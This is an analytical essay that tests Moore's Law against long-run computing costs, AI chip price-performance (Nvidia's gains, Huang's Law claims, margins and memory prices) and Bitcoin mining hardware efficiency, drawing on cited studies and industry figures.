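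The industry had never followed Dennard's rules exactly. According to Horowitz and colleagues, chip makers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, while lines shrank from 2 micrometres to 0.5. This was possible because switching to CMOS, a more efficient type of circuit, had cut power roughly tenfold. Chip makers then lowered the voltage in step with line width until the 130-nanometre generation, when it would have been about 1.3 volts. Meanwhile, designers doubled clock speeds with each generation, much faster than transistors were speeding up, and power per unit area rose 30-fold. When the voltage stopped falling, chips were already close to the limits of cooling.

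Clock speeds have been flat since 2004, according to the magazine Asterisk. Chip makers turned to parallel designs and more specialised chips, and AI chips rely on both approaches. Parallel designs save power because two circuits that each run at half speed can do the same work as one at full speed while using less power. For specialised chips, *Arch2030* (Ceze, Hill and Wenisch, 2016) cites energy savings of up to 10,000-fold per operation compared with running software on a general-purpose chip.

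Engineers had long expected leakage to become a problem. According to a forum comment under the heading *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, the 1974 paper had already identified it as a limit. In 1995 Davari, Dennard and Shahidi concluded that leakage would not be much of a problem until 2004, which was remarkably accurate. It was much harder to predict whether engineers would find a way around it.

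### The longer record of computing costs

Computation was getting cheaper before the microchip was invented. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) collected prices and performance for 253 devices, including mechanical calculators, vacuum-tube machines and modern microprocessors. Its unit of computing power is roughly that of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. Nordhaus rated early machines by how long they took to add, and later ones by a formula or standard tests on more complex tasks. Performance had improved between 1.7 trillion-fold and 76 trillion-fold since manual arithmetic, depending on the measure.

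Almost all of this improvement came after growth sped up around the Second World War. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001), an earlier version of the study, estimated that efficiency improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the war and that computer power grew 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001. Those rates correspond to doubling every 30 years before the war and every 19 months from 1940. Compounded, they give a total improvement of about 4 trillion times, which is within the later paper's range.

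The fast trend therefore began about 25 years before Moore's paper, when computers used relays and vacuum tubes. Moore's Law describes the technology that later continued it. Computation may likewise keep getting cheaper after transistors stop shrinking, but continuing the trend took entirely new kinds of machine, and nobody can count on another arriving in time. Nordhaus had to join several different measures of performance, so his record is better for measuring change over decades than over a few years.

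### When did Moore's Law slow down?

The answer depends on which benefit of smaller transistors we measure.

| Measure | When progress slowed or stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switching operation | By 2005, as voltage stopped falling | Horowitz and colleagues |
| Clock speed | 2004 | Asterisk |
| Cost per transistor | 2011 | Asterisk |
| Transistor density | Still growing exponentially when GPT-4 was new | Asterisk |

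A single processor core (the part of a chip that carries out a sequence of instructions) can still improve when its clock speed is flat, because designers can get more work out of each cycle. But programs no longer sped up automatically at the old rate with each new generation of chips.

The date when cost per transistor stopped falling is the most important for Moore's original claim and probably the least certain. It comes from one consulting firm, International Business Strategies, which estimates that the cost stopped falling with the 28-nanometre generation and has since risen. If the estimates are right, Moore's Law in its 1965 sense ended around 2011, even though manufacturers kept fitting more transistors on each chip.

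*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) takes new types of chip and cloud computing into account and finds that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly, and that the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s. Computation can get cheaper while the cost per transistor stays flat if each transistor does more useful work, as it can in a specialised chip.

Grace (2017) found a much sharper slowdown. A tenfold fall in the price of computing had taken about four years and now seemed to take about twelve, equivalent to computing per dollar doubling every 43 months instead of every 14. Grace warned that the data were full of conflicting numbers and that errors of this size could hide several years of progress. The earlier rate also came from an unusually fast period. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* derives the same rate from Nordhaus's figures for the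 1980s and 1990s, and that rate is faster than his average for 1940 to 2001. Part of the apparent slowdown may be a return to a more normal rate.

People have also announced the end of Moore's Law too early. In 2016 Ceze and colleagues reported a growing consensus that the classical way of shrinking transistors would end within six to nine years. They noted that Intel had gone from two major chip designs per manufacturing generation to three, so each generation lasted longer. But transistor density kept rising afterward.

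### Was it a self-fulfilling prophecy?

Moore made his forecast partly to encourage customers to use the most advanced chips in their new computers, and the prediction became self-fulfilling, according to the Computer History Museum's *Moore’s “Law” prevails for 50 years*.

A shared timetable plausibly helped keep Moore's Law going. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, materials and design software, often from different companies. Suppliers risk having no customers if they are ready two years early, and delaying everyone else if they are two years late. A shared timetable reduces both risks. The industry's timetable was the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which Ceze and colleagues describe as instrumental in coordinating technology, manufacturing and system design.

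However, computing was improving quickly long before there was a Moore's Law to fulfil. The industry also failed to keep doubling the number of components every year after 1975, even though Moore had made that rate famous. Clock speeds stalled around 2004 while the roadmap was still in use. By 2016 the Semiconductor Industry Association had stopped updating the roadmap, because there was no longer a clear way to continue scaling. A successor, run by the engineering society IEEE, still tracks the industry's plans. A roadmap seems to have helped mainly when engineers already had a good idea of how to take the next step.

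Expectations probably helped set the pace, but only within the range that physics and budgets allowed. We can't say how large the effect was, because there was no chip industry without a shared timetable to compare with the real one.

### What each doubling cost

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it took to keep Moore's Law going. They define research productivity as the growth rate of the technology divided by the effective number of researchers:

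research productivity = growth rate / effective researchers

They assumed that density grew steadily at 35 percent a year (0.35 log points, or a doubling every two years). To estimate the effective number of researchers, they divided the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the average income of men with university degrees. This measures spending in units of skilled labour rather than the number of people in laboratories. Because not all of a company's research concerns chips, they used patents to estimate the share that does.

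Research effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while chip density kept growing at the same rate, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. It fell 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years. At 2014 productivity, the 1971 level of research effort would have taken about 36 years to double chip density instead of two.

The factor of 18 depends on which spending counts as research on Moore's Law. For the whole industry, the factor is 8 under the narrowest definition and 26 under the broadest. Counting only Intel gives 347, but this mostly reflects the company's own growth, since it accounted for just 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971. Missing data from the early years could exaggerate the increase, so Bloom and colleagues tried to limit this by including firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild. If Moore's Law slowed before 2014, research productivity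 fell more than they estimated.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on an early draft, objected to treating exponential growth as normal. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add vastly more transistors than a doubling in 1971 did, and would unsurprisingly need more researchers. Each researcher has become far more productive if productivity is measured by transistors added rather than by percentage growth.

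This is a reasonable objection to saying that ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. But the objection does not help a forecaster who wants to extend an exponential trend, because the forecast depends on the next doubling.

Factories also became much more expensive, a cost not included in research budgets. Under Rock's law, an industry rule of thumb, the price of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Transistors can still get cheaper if a factory's output grows faster than its price. For example, if output doubles every two years, the factory cost per transistor halves every four years. If output growth slows while factory prices keep rising, the savings shrink and can disappear.

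A forecaster who extends a straight line on a logarithmic chart is therefore also forecasting inputs. Moore's Law required research effort to double about every ten years, which a growing industry could afford for decades. Chip research effort took 43 years to grow 18-fold. At Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5-fold growth a year, the cost of training leading AI models rises that much in about two years and four months. The two are different kinds of spending, but AI developers have far less time to find the money for each increase.

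## Testing AI chips against Moore's Law

The computation that a dollar of AI hardware buys has grown at about the pace of Moore's Law, or slightly faster. The peak speed of a single chip has grown about twice as fast, largely because newer chips use lower-precision arithmetic. Claims of a million-fold gain in a decade also include gains from putting more chips in each system.

### What a dollar of AI hardware buys

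Epoch AI based its price-performance series on 24 AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025. For each quarter it calculated:

performance per dollar = combined performance of all chips sold / total spending on them

Performance here means a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. A chip that does twice as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers therefore has the same performance at both precisions. Prices are in 2025 dollars and cover the processor but not the server.

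The fitted growth rate is 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent range equivalent to doubling every 1.4 to 2.3 years. A two-year doubling falls within that range, so these data don't show that AI chips have beaten Moore's Law. Price-performance in the last quarter was 2.5 times its level eleven quarters earlier, which is growth of 40 percent a year, almost exactly Moore's pace. The fitted line is steeper because most of the progress came late. Price-performance grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Three years of data contain only one big change of generation, so the rate depends a lot on where the series starts and ends.

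We can check it against a longer period. Nvidia released the P100 in April 2016 and began selling the GB300 in the second quarter of 2025, about nine years later.

| GB300 compared with P100 | Growth over nine years | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of one chip | about 200× | 1.80× | 14 months |
| Price, adjusted for inflation | about 5.5× | 1.21× | 44 months |
| Performance per dollar | about 37× | 1.49× | 21 months |
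| A two-year doubling, for comparison | 23× | 1.41× | 24 months |

In log points, performance per dollar grew about 1.16 times as fast as a two-year doubling. The yearly rate's close match to Epoch's fitted 49 percent is partly luck, because the comparison uses only two chips. But the comparison does make a rate far above Moore's Law look unlikely.

Figures from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index are consistent with this. *AI's great compression* (Buntz, 2025) reports that the speed of AI hardware on 16-bit numbers has grown 43 percent a year and its energy efficiency 40 percent. It also quotes the index as saying that costs drop 30 percent a year, but under a heading that says price-performance improves 30 percent a year. If costs fall 30 percent a year, a dollar buys 43 percent more each year (1/0.7 = 1.43), which is a doubling every 23 months, slightly faster than Moore's Law. If a dollar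 buys 30 percent more each year, the doubling time is 32 months, much slower than Moore's Law.

### Where a 5,000-fold gain came from

Nvidia's own figures for single chips are much higher. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, reported that the peak inference speed of a single Nvidia chip had risen 5,000-fold in 12 years. Doubling every two years would have produced a 64-fold increase. Dally also broke the gain down by source.

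| Source of the gain | Factor | Share in log points |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats, from 32 bits down to 4 | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions, including matrix units | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 to 4 nanometres | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 8% |
| Larger die area | 2 | 8% |
| All five | 4,800 | 100% |

Shorter numbers save a lot of circuitry because a multiplier works much like long multiplication. Multiplying a pair of four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit products, while a pair of two-digit numbers takes four. Designers can therefore fit many more multipliers on a chip if each handles fewer bits, and AI models tolerate the rounding errors surprisingly well. When Dally presented an earlier version of this breakdown in 2023, he called number formats "the biggest gain", according to StatNano (2023).

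Matrix units save energy by doing more work per instruction. In Dally's example, fetching and decoding an instruction and its data takes about 30 picojoules, while the arithmetic in a simple multiply-and-add takes 1.5. A matrix instruction does a whole block of multiplications for the same overhead, so the overhead falls from 20 times the energy used for arithmetic to about a fifth of it.

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. It doubles the peak speed only if developers set half the numbers in the model to zero in a pattern the chip can use, so many users never get this speedup.

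Smaller transistors directly contributed only a factor of three, partly because shrinking them now saves much less energy than it did under Dennard scaling. But this figure probably understates what Moore's Law contributed, since designers also needed the extra transistors to build the matrix units.

Without number formats and sparsity, the gain falls from 4,800-fold to 75-fold, a doubling every 23 months. So a chip's ability to do the same arithmetic has improved at almost exactly the pace of Moore's Law. Epoch's series only partly removes the effect of lower precision. Going from 32 bits to 4 cuts the bit count 8-fold, but Dally credits it with a 32-fold gain, so some of the benefit probably remains in Epoch's 49 percent.

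Newer chips also use more electricity. Energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold over the same 12 years, which implies that the newest chip, the B200, draws about four times as much power as its 2012 predecessor. Excluding the factor of 32 for number formats, efficiency grew 39-fold, or 36 percent a year, close to the AI Index's 40 percent.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory, has grown much more slowly than arithmetic. According to Hot Chips (2025), the GTX 580, the gaming card used to train AlexNet, could do 1.58 trillion operations a second and read 192 gigabytes a second. The B200 can do 20,000 trillion operations and read 8,000 gigabytes a second, so arithmetic has grown almost 13,000-fold and bandwidth 42-fold. Shorter numbers help here too, because 4-bit numbers take up an eighth of the space of 32-bit ones. Even so, the B200 has to do about 40 times as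 much arithmetic as the GTX 580 with each number it reads to keep its circuits busy. When a model writes text, the chip has to read the model's numbers again for each new word fragment, so it often waits for memory. Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can then use each number it reads for all of them.

### Which gains can continue

Lower precision is close to its limit. A 4-bit number can take 16 values, and the number of bits can be halved only twice more, to a single bit with two values. Further improvements to matrix units would also add little. Their overhead is about a fifth of the useful energy, so removing all of it would improve efficiency by a factor of only about 1.2.

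Chips can keep getting larger, but this does little to increase the computing power that a fixed budget can buy. Lithography machines cannot print a die much bigger than about 800 square millimetres, so Nvidia joined two dies of that size to make the B200. It could join more, but each extra die costs about as much as the last. Higher power draw has a similar drawback, because a data centre with a fixed electricity supply can run fewer chips if each one uses more power.

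The manufacturing process can improve again with each generation, although a factor of three in 12 years is only 10 percent a year.

Nvidia's step from the H100 to the B200 shows the problem. In Hot Chips' *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Dally's breakdown ended with the H100 and came to a 1,000-fold gain. The 2024 version, which ends with the B200, adds factors of 2 for 4-bit numbers, 2 for the second die and 1.2 for the process, which together account for almost all of the fivefold increase in speed. Nvidia can expect to repeat only the 1.2-fold process gain without using more silicon.

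Dally expected another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, but gave no date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, expected hardware to become at most about 100 times as cost-efficient and energy-efficient within 15 years, mostly through better chip design. That limit works out to 36 percent a year, the bottom of Epoch's range. Price-performance has probably grown faster than this rate so far, but the evidence covers only a few years.

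Progress need not slow just because today's sources of improvement are running out. An engineer listing possible improvements in 2012 might easily have missed matrix units, which later provided a 12.5-fold gain. But a trend that needs new inventions is less dependable than one that follows from a known method. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, reports Dally's view that every new processor now takes fresh ingenuity, whereas a generation ago engineers could mostly rely on the physics of smaller transistors.

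### Huang's Law and the million-fold claims

"Huang's Law", named after Nvidia's longtime head Jensen Huang, has referred to several very different growth rates. According to The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*, Huang promoted the idea of a new law at Nvidia's GTC conference, and others picked up the name. One of them, Christopher Mims, defined it in a 2020 Wall Street Journal column as AI chips more than doubling in performance every two years, a standard that Moore's Law almost meets. Dally later used the name for a 1,000-fold gain in ten years, and Huang himself has claimed far more.

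| Claim | What grew | Doubling time | Speed compared with a two-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mims: more than 2× in two years | Performance of AI chips | under 24 months | more than 1 |
| Dally: 1,000× in ten years | Inference speed of one chip | 12 months | 2.0 times |
| Huang: 1 million× in ten years | AI, or AI processing | 6 months | 4.0 times |
| Huang: 40 million× in ten years | Nvidia's largest systems | 4.8 months | 5.1 times |

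The million-fold figure goes back at least to a keynote covered in BigDATAwire's *Nvidia CEO Touts a ‘Million X’ Speedup in AI* (2022), and it has referred to different things on different occasions. On an earnings call quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024), it referred to the AI processing performance of Nvidia's GPUs. At London Tech Week, according to Tom's Hardware's *'In the last 10 years, AI has advanced 1 million times'*, it referred to the progress of AI itself over ten years.

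Huang's figure for Moore's Law has also changed. On the earnings call he said that Moore's Law "in its best days" would have delivered 100-fold growth in a decade, which implies a doubling every 18 months. In a Stanford lecture summarised in The AI Corner's *NVIDIA's CEO handed Stanford students the playbook for the next 10 years*, the figure was 10-fold, which implies a doubling every 36 months. A doubling every two years gives 32-fold growth. On a log scale, the same million-fold gain is therefore three times as fast as Moore's Law if the law gives 100-fold growth, four times if it gives 32-fold and six times if it gives 10-fold.

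Nvidia's chief scientist puts the speed gain of a single chip at 1,000-fold, far short of a million-fold. Nvidia's *Wide Horizons* presents single-GPU gains as only part of the million-fold advance, which it links to scaling up to systems the size of a data centre. Connecting thousands of chips so that they work as one computer is an engineering achievement, but the buyer pays for every chip, so the resulting gain isn't comparable to Moore's Law.

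We can take the larger claim apart in more detail. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA GTC 2026 Keynote with Jensen Huang*, claimed "40 million times more compute in just ten years". He began with the DGX-1 of 2016, which had eight P100s and a speed of 170 teraflops (trillion operations per second), and ended with the Vera Rubin platform, whose main rack has 72 GPUs and reaches 3.6 million teraflops. One rack is about 21,000 times as fast as the DGX-1:

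- The number of GPUs rose 9-fold.
- The numbers became 4 times shorter, from 16 bits to 4.
- The remaining gain per GPU is about 590-fold.

A 590-fold gain in ten years means a doubling time of 13 months, but it ignores price. If a Rubin GPU cost 5.5 times as much as a P100, as the GB300 does, the gain per dollar would be about 107-fold, or 60 percent a year. Rubin chips probably cost more than that, so the actual rate is probably lower. The rack's 21,000-fold gain is also about 1,900 times smaller than the 40 million-fold gain Huang claimed. He did not explain the difference when he made the claim, but it presumably comes from counting many racks together.

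Huang's claim about Nvidia's previous generation is harder to dismiss. He said that better transistors alone would have made it about 1.5 times as good as the Hopper chips before it, but that it delivered 35 times as much output per watt. Output here means how much text a complete system produces at a chosen speed for each user. The 35-fold gain is for the fast services that earn the most money, where older systems struggle. At a high enough speed, the old system cannot deliver at all and the ratio becomes infinite. Software also contributes to such figures. In another of Huang's examples, new software raised the output of the same machines about sevenfold.

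On Epoch's measure, the GB200 offers only about 1.8 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and the GB300 about 2.3 times. Both Epoch's and Huang's comparisons can be right. Epoch's measures peak arithmetic per dollar, which leaves out improvements in memory, networking and software. Huang's includes those improvements, but only for the workload where they help most.

### Why the price is so far above the cost

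AI developers care about the purchase price of a chip, which includes the seller's margin as well as the production cost that Moore's Law describes. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that Nvidia's gross margin on a B200, the share of the price left after production costs, is about 80 percent. That implies a price of about $32,000, five times the production cost. Memory makes up $2,900 of the production cost and packaging $1,100.

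The two logic dies in Nvidia's B200, which do the arithmetic, account for less than 15 percent of the chip's production cost. Epoch AI assumes that a 12-inch wafer costs $17,000 and that about 60 percent of the dies work. Roughly 65 dies of 800 square millimetres fit on a wafer, so about 39 work, and the two in each B200 cost about $870 together. If these dies cost nothing and Nvidia passed on the whole saving, the price of a B200 would fall by only about 3 percent. The semiconductor industry now helps buyers of AI chips mainly by making each die more powerful.

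Margins can change price-performance without any change in technology. If Nvidia's margin on a chip fell from 80 to 60 percent, the price would halve and performance per dollar would double. Margins also complicate comparisons between companies. In Epoch's data, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and Nvidia's GB300 offers 2.3 times. But Epoch bases the TPU's cost on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while it bases the GB300's on what customers pay Nvidia. If Google charged outside buyers a 60 percent margin, its advantage would disappear.

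Nvidia's actual margins are somewhat lower than 80 percent because it sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems, which probably have lower margins. Its overall gross margin was 74.8 percent in the quarter ending in October 2026, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

Scarce components help explain why Nvidia can charge so much. Advanced packaging mounts the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a layer of very fine wiring. If a finished package fails its test, the maker loses all the dies and memory in it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's supply of this packaging and of high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production. The industry could have made many more logic dies for AI, but it lacked the packaging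 and memory to turn them into working AI chips.

### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made from stacks of DRAM, the type of memory that computers and phones use. Epoch AI found that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. DRAM makers shifted production towards HBM and server memory, leaving less for other buyers. Conventional DRAM prices rose 45 to 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025, and the research firm TrendForce forecast a further rise of 55 to 60 percent in the following quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026).

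Those increases continued through 2026. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4 percent. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high (4.69/1.04), although some of the increase reflects a shift towards more expensive types of memory.

Memory doesn't seem likely to become cheaper or easier to get soon. TrendForce expects prices to rise another 10 to 15 percent in the last quarter of 2026 and then more slowly through 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Its quarterly forecasts for 2027 add up to a rise of 8 to 31 percent over the year. Supply could shrink even as price growth slows. Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expect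 the leading manufacturers' supply to fall by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters.

TrendForce's 2027 price range for HBM4, the newest generation, works out at $24 to $44 per gigabyte. Epoch assumed $14 to $17 for the older HBM in the B200. If the B200's 192 gigabytes cost as much as HBM4, its production cost would rise from $6,400 to between $8,100 and $12,000. The effect on buyers would depend on Nvidia:

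| Nvidia's response | Rise in the price of a B200 |
|---|---|
| Absorbs the extra cost | none |
| Passes on only the extra cost | 5–17% |
| Keeps its 80 percent margin | 27–87% |

Nvidia has so far absorbed part of the increase by honouring prices it had already agreed, and it expects its gross margin to fall to 71 or 72 percent in the quarter ending in January 2027. If prices stayed the same, that fall would correspond to a rise of about 13 percent in production costs. Nvidia plans new pricing for the following fiscal year. Dagens PS's *Nvidia varnar* (2026) relays industry reports that the company has already told some large customers to expect server prices to rise by more than 15 percent. At Epoch's growth rate, a 15 percent price rise would cancel about four months of progress in price-performance.

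Some estimates of the shortage's effect look too high. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory will make up 47 percent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while their total capital spending grows 50 percent in 2027. If so, their spending on everything else, including buildings, power equipment and the rest of each AI chip, would fall by about 9 percent in 2027. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's expectation that its own revenue will grow about 75 percent in roughly the same period.

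Epoch's price-performance series misses most of the shortage because it ends in 2025. It also gives almost every chip a single price for its whole time on sale, so adding newer sales figures would not capture later price rises. Anyone who extends the 49 percent trend into 2026 and 2027 should check it against the prices buyers pay.

### How far the semiconductor analogy goes

Moore's Law is a good guide to how much AI chips have improved per dollar over the past decade. The gains also came about in a similar way, with lower precision and matrix units contributing to AI chips much as clever circuit design did to early chips. Moore forecast a slower doubling once the gains from circuit design were nearly used up, and the same reasoning would justify expecting AI chips to improve more slowly unless engineers find new sources of similarly large gains.

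The analogy is much less useful for predicting the price of AI hardware over the next year or two. That price depends heavily on Nvidia's margin and the supply of memory, and both can change more in a year than the technology does. Chips could be cheaper in 2028 because memory makers had opened new factories or Nvidia had lost its pricing power, even if chip design had not sped up.

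## Separating better machines from more spending in Bitcoin mining

Between 2010 and 2020 the Bitcoin network's hash rate doubled about every three and a half months, seven times as fast as Moore's Law. More than half of that growth came from miners using more electricity. Their machines also improved very quickly, but mostly in one burst when miners switched to ASICs. After that, efficiency doubled about every two years.

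### From home computers to mining chips

*Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (Taylor, 2013) described how Bitcoin's early users organised and financed their own chip industry, whose chips were orders of magnitude better at mining than anything Intel, Nvidia or AMD could offer. Taylor (2017) extended the history to chips with 16-nanometre features.

Mining began in January 2009 on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. Programmers released the first public mining software for GPUs in September and October 2010. A typical homemade rig had five GPUs hung in open air above one cheap motherboard. Each GPU drew about 300 watts, so successful miners soon moved to warehouses with cheap industrial power.

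In June 2011 miners began using FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. FPGAs needed much less electricity than GPUs but cost more for the same hash rate. They might have replaced GPUs anyway, but the first ASICs arrived in January 2013 and made both unprofitable.

The table gives the energy each type of machine needs to compute a trillion hashes (J/TH). Most figures come from Taylor. The CPU and GPU figures come from *ASIC Clouds* (Magaki, Khazraee and colleagues, 2016), and the last row comes from *The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased* (Song and Aste, 2020).

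| Example | Arrival of the type or machine | J/TH | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two desktop CPUs | January 2009 | 2,400,000 | |
| AMD 7970 GPU | September 2010 | 419,000 | 5.7× |
| Board with four FPGAs | June 2011 | 45,000 | 9× |
| 130 nm ASIC (Block Erupter) | January 2013 | 7,600 | 6× |
| 55 nm ASIC (BitFury) | mid-2013 | 800 | 9.5× |
| 16 nm ASIC (Antminer S9) | June 2016 | 98 | 8× |
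| Antminer S19 Pro | March 2020 | 30 | 3.3× |

### Why ASICs gained so much

Each guess in Bitcoin mining requires running the SHA-256 hash function twice. One run consists of 64 rounds of simple steps, such as adding 32-bit numbers and shifting their digits. Each round needs the result of the previous one, so a miner can't speed up a single guess by splitting it among many circuits. But the guesses don't depend on each other, so a miner can work on any number of them at once.

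A chip designer can therefore build 128 small circuits in a row, one for each round of the two hashes. At every tick of the chip's clock, each circuit passes its result to the next, so the row takes in a new guess and finishes an earlier one. The chip needs almost no memory because everything a guess requires moves along the row with it. It also doesn't have to fetch or interpret instructions, since it always does the same computation.

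Magaki and colleagues designed a row like this for a 28-nanometre process. The row took up 0.66 square millimetres and made 830 million guesses a second using about 1.3 watts. The AMD 7970, a complete GPU, made 680 million guesses a second using 285 watts.

They then reduced the voltage from 1 volt to 0.49, which cut the energy per guess to about a quarter, since energy is proportional to the square of the voltage. The circuits ran at only a quarter of their original speed, but this hardly matters in mining, where a thousand slow circuits are as good as 250 fast ones. A complete server, including losses in the power supply, used about 1/820 as much energy per guess as the GPU. Both chips were made with a 28-nanometre process, so none of this gain came from finer manufacturing.

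### Splitting the ten-billion-fold growth

Song and Aste found that the network went from 10<sup>15</sup> hashes a day in September 2010 to 10<sup>25</sup> in May 2020. A ten-billion-fold increase is 33.2 doublings, and 116 months divided by 33.2 gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. We can split the growth into two parts:

growth of hash rate = growth of electricity use × growth of efficiency

Song and Aste fitted a trend line to the most efficient machines and reported that efficiency doubled every 10 months. Over 116 months, that makes 11.6 doublings, a gain of about 3,100-fold. Electricity use must then have grown by the remaining factor of about 3.2 million.

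The estimate changes considerably if we use the machines themselves instead of the trend line. Rounding explains part of the difference, because the fitted rate of 0.0025 a day implies a doubling time of 9.1 months and a gain of 6,800-fold. The choice of starting machine has a larger effect.

| Basis for the efficiency gain | Efficiency | Electricity | Electricity's share in log points |
|---|---|---|---|
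| Trend line, doubling every 10 months | 3,100× | 3.2 million× | 65% |
| From the best GPU to the S19 Pro | 8,800× | 1.1 million× | 61% |
| From a low-power CPU to the S19 Pro | 29,000× | 340,000× | 55% |
| From two desktop CPUs to the S19 Pro | 80,000× | 130,000× | 51% |

The GPU row fits best with Song and Aste's method, which assumes that everyone mines with the most efficient machine available. It also fits their estimate that the daily energy bill rose from about $3 in 2010 to over $4 million in early 2020. Their abstract gives a ten-million-fold increase in energy use, but that would mean efficiency improved only 1,000-fold, which doesn't match their list of machines.

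In September 2010, the network made about 12 billion guesses a second. Efficient GPUs could have done this with 3 kilowatts, roughly the power of an electric kettle. The same calculation for May 2020 gives 3.5 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. But the first public GPU software only appeared in September 2010, so many miners were probably still using CPUs. This would make the true gain in efficiency larger, and the growth in electricity use smaller, than in the GPU row.

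The assumption that every miner used the best machine is also wrong for 2020. According to MiningBoard's *bitcoin mining hardware history*, the Antminer S9 remained the industry's main machine for four or five years after its release in 2016, and it needs about three times as much electricity per hash as the S19 Pro. An estimate for autumn 2018 put the network's consumption at 73 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 8.3 gigawatts. That is more than twice what the best-machine method gives for May 2020. The method understates electricity use at both ends of the decade, so the errors partly cancel in the growth factor.

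Miners pay for hardware and maintenance as well as electricity. Song and Aste thought these would add perhaps 10 to 20 percent to the electricity bill, but Magaki and colleagues estimated that electricity was a much smaller part of the total. In their cheapest design, it made up about 14 percent of the cost, servers 35 percent and the data centre 38 percent, with interest making up the rest. They assumed cheap power at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and new servers every 18 months, so electricity would be a larger share for a miner who paid more for power or kept machines longer.

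This disagreement has a big effect on estimates of total spending but a smaller one on estimates of its growth. A $450 AMD 7970 made 0.675 billion guesses a second and a $2,100 Antminer S9 made 13,500 billion, so the hardware price per guess fell about 4,300-fold. Energy per guess fell by almost exactly the same factor. Measuring guesses per dollar of hardware instead of guesses per joule would therefore have given a similar split between better machines and more spending, at least up to 2016.

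### A burst of progress, then Moore's pace

The average doubling time of about 10 months describes none of the decade's main phases well, as Song and Aste's list of the best machines shows:

| Period | Gain in efficiency | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2009 to January 2013, from GPUs to an early ASIC | 28× | 8 months |
| January 2013 to September 2014, early ASICs | 50× | 3.6 months |
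| September 2014 to March 2020, later ASICs | 6.2× | 25 months |

The 50-fold gain came largely from catching up with the rest of the chip industry. The first mining ASICs used a very old 130-nanometre process because it was cheap. Xie, Davidson and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing* that a set of lithography masks cost $290,000 for a 130-nanometre chip and $5.7 million for a 16-nanometre one. ASICMiner, which made the first mining ASIC, had raised only about $160,000 by selling shares online.

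Once ASICs had proved profitable, investors funded more advanced ones. Mining chips reached 55 nanometres in mid-2013, 28 in October 2013 and 16 by mid-2015. Line widths usually shrink by a factor of about 1.4 per generation, so going from 130 to 16 nanometres takes about six generations, or 12 years at the industry's normal pace. Mining companies did it in two and a half years, then had to wait for each new process like the rest of the industry.

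Smaller transistors didn't always make a better machine. BitFury's 55-nanometre chip used less energy per hash than the first 28-nanometre chips from HashFast and CoinTerra, which came out several months later. Taylor thinks this contributed to HashFast and CoinTerra going out of business.

A forecaster who extended the 10-month doubling trend from September 2014 would have predicted a nearly 100-fold gain by March 2020. The actual gain was about sixfold. To avoid this mistake, the forecaster would have had to notice that mining chips would soon finish catching up with existing chip technology.

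The hash rate also grew in bursts. Song and Aste found that it doubled every 33 days from mid-2010 to mid-2011, every 261 days until early 2013, every 38 days until early 2015, and every 198 days until early 2020. The dates must be approximate, since these rates together give more than ten-billion-fold growth. The fast periods began around when GPUs and ASICs arrived, but better machines explain only part of them. Doubling every 33 days means growing about 2,100-fold in a year, while a GPU was only about six times as efficient as a pair of desktop CPUs. Most of the growth must have come from people adding machines, which became worth buying as the price of bitcoin soared.

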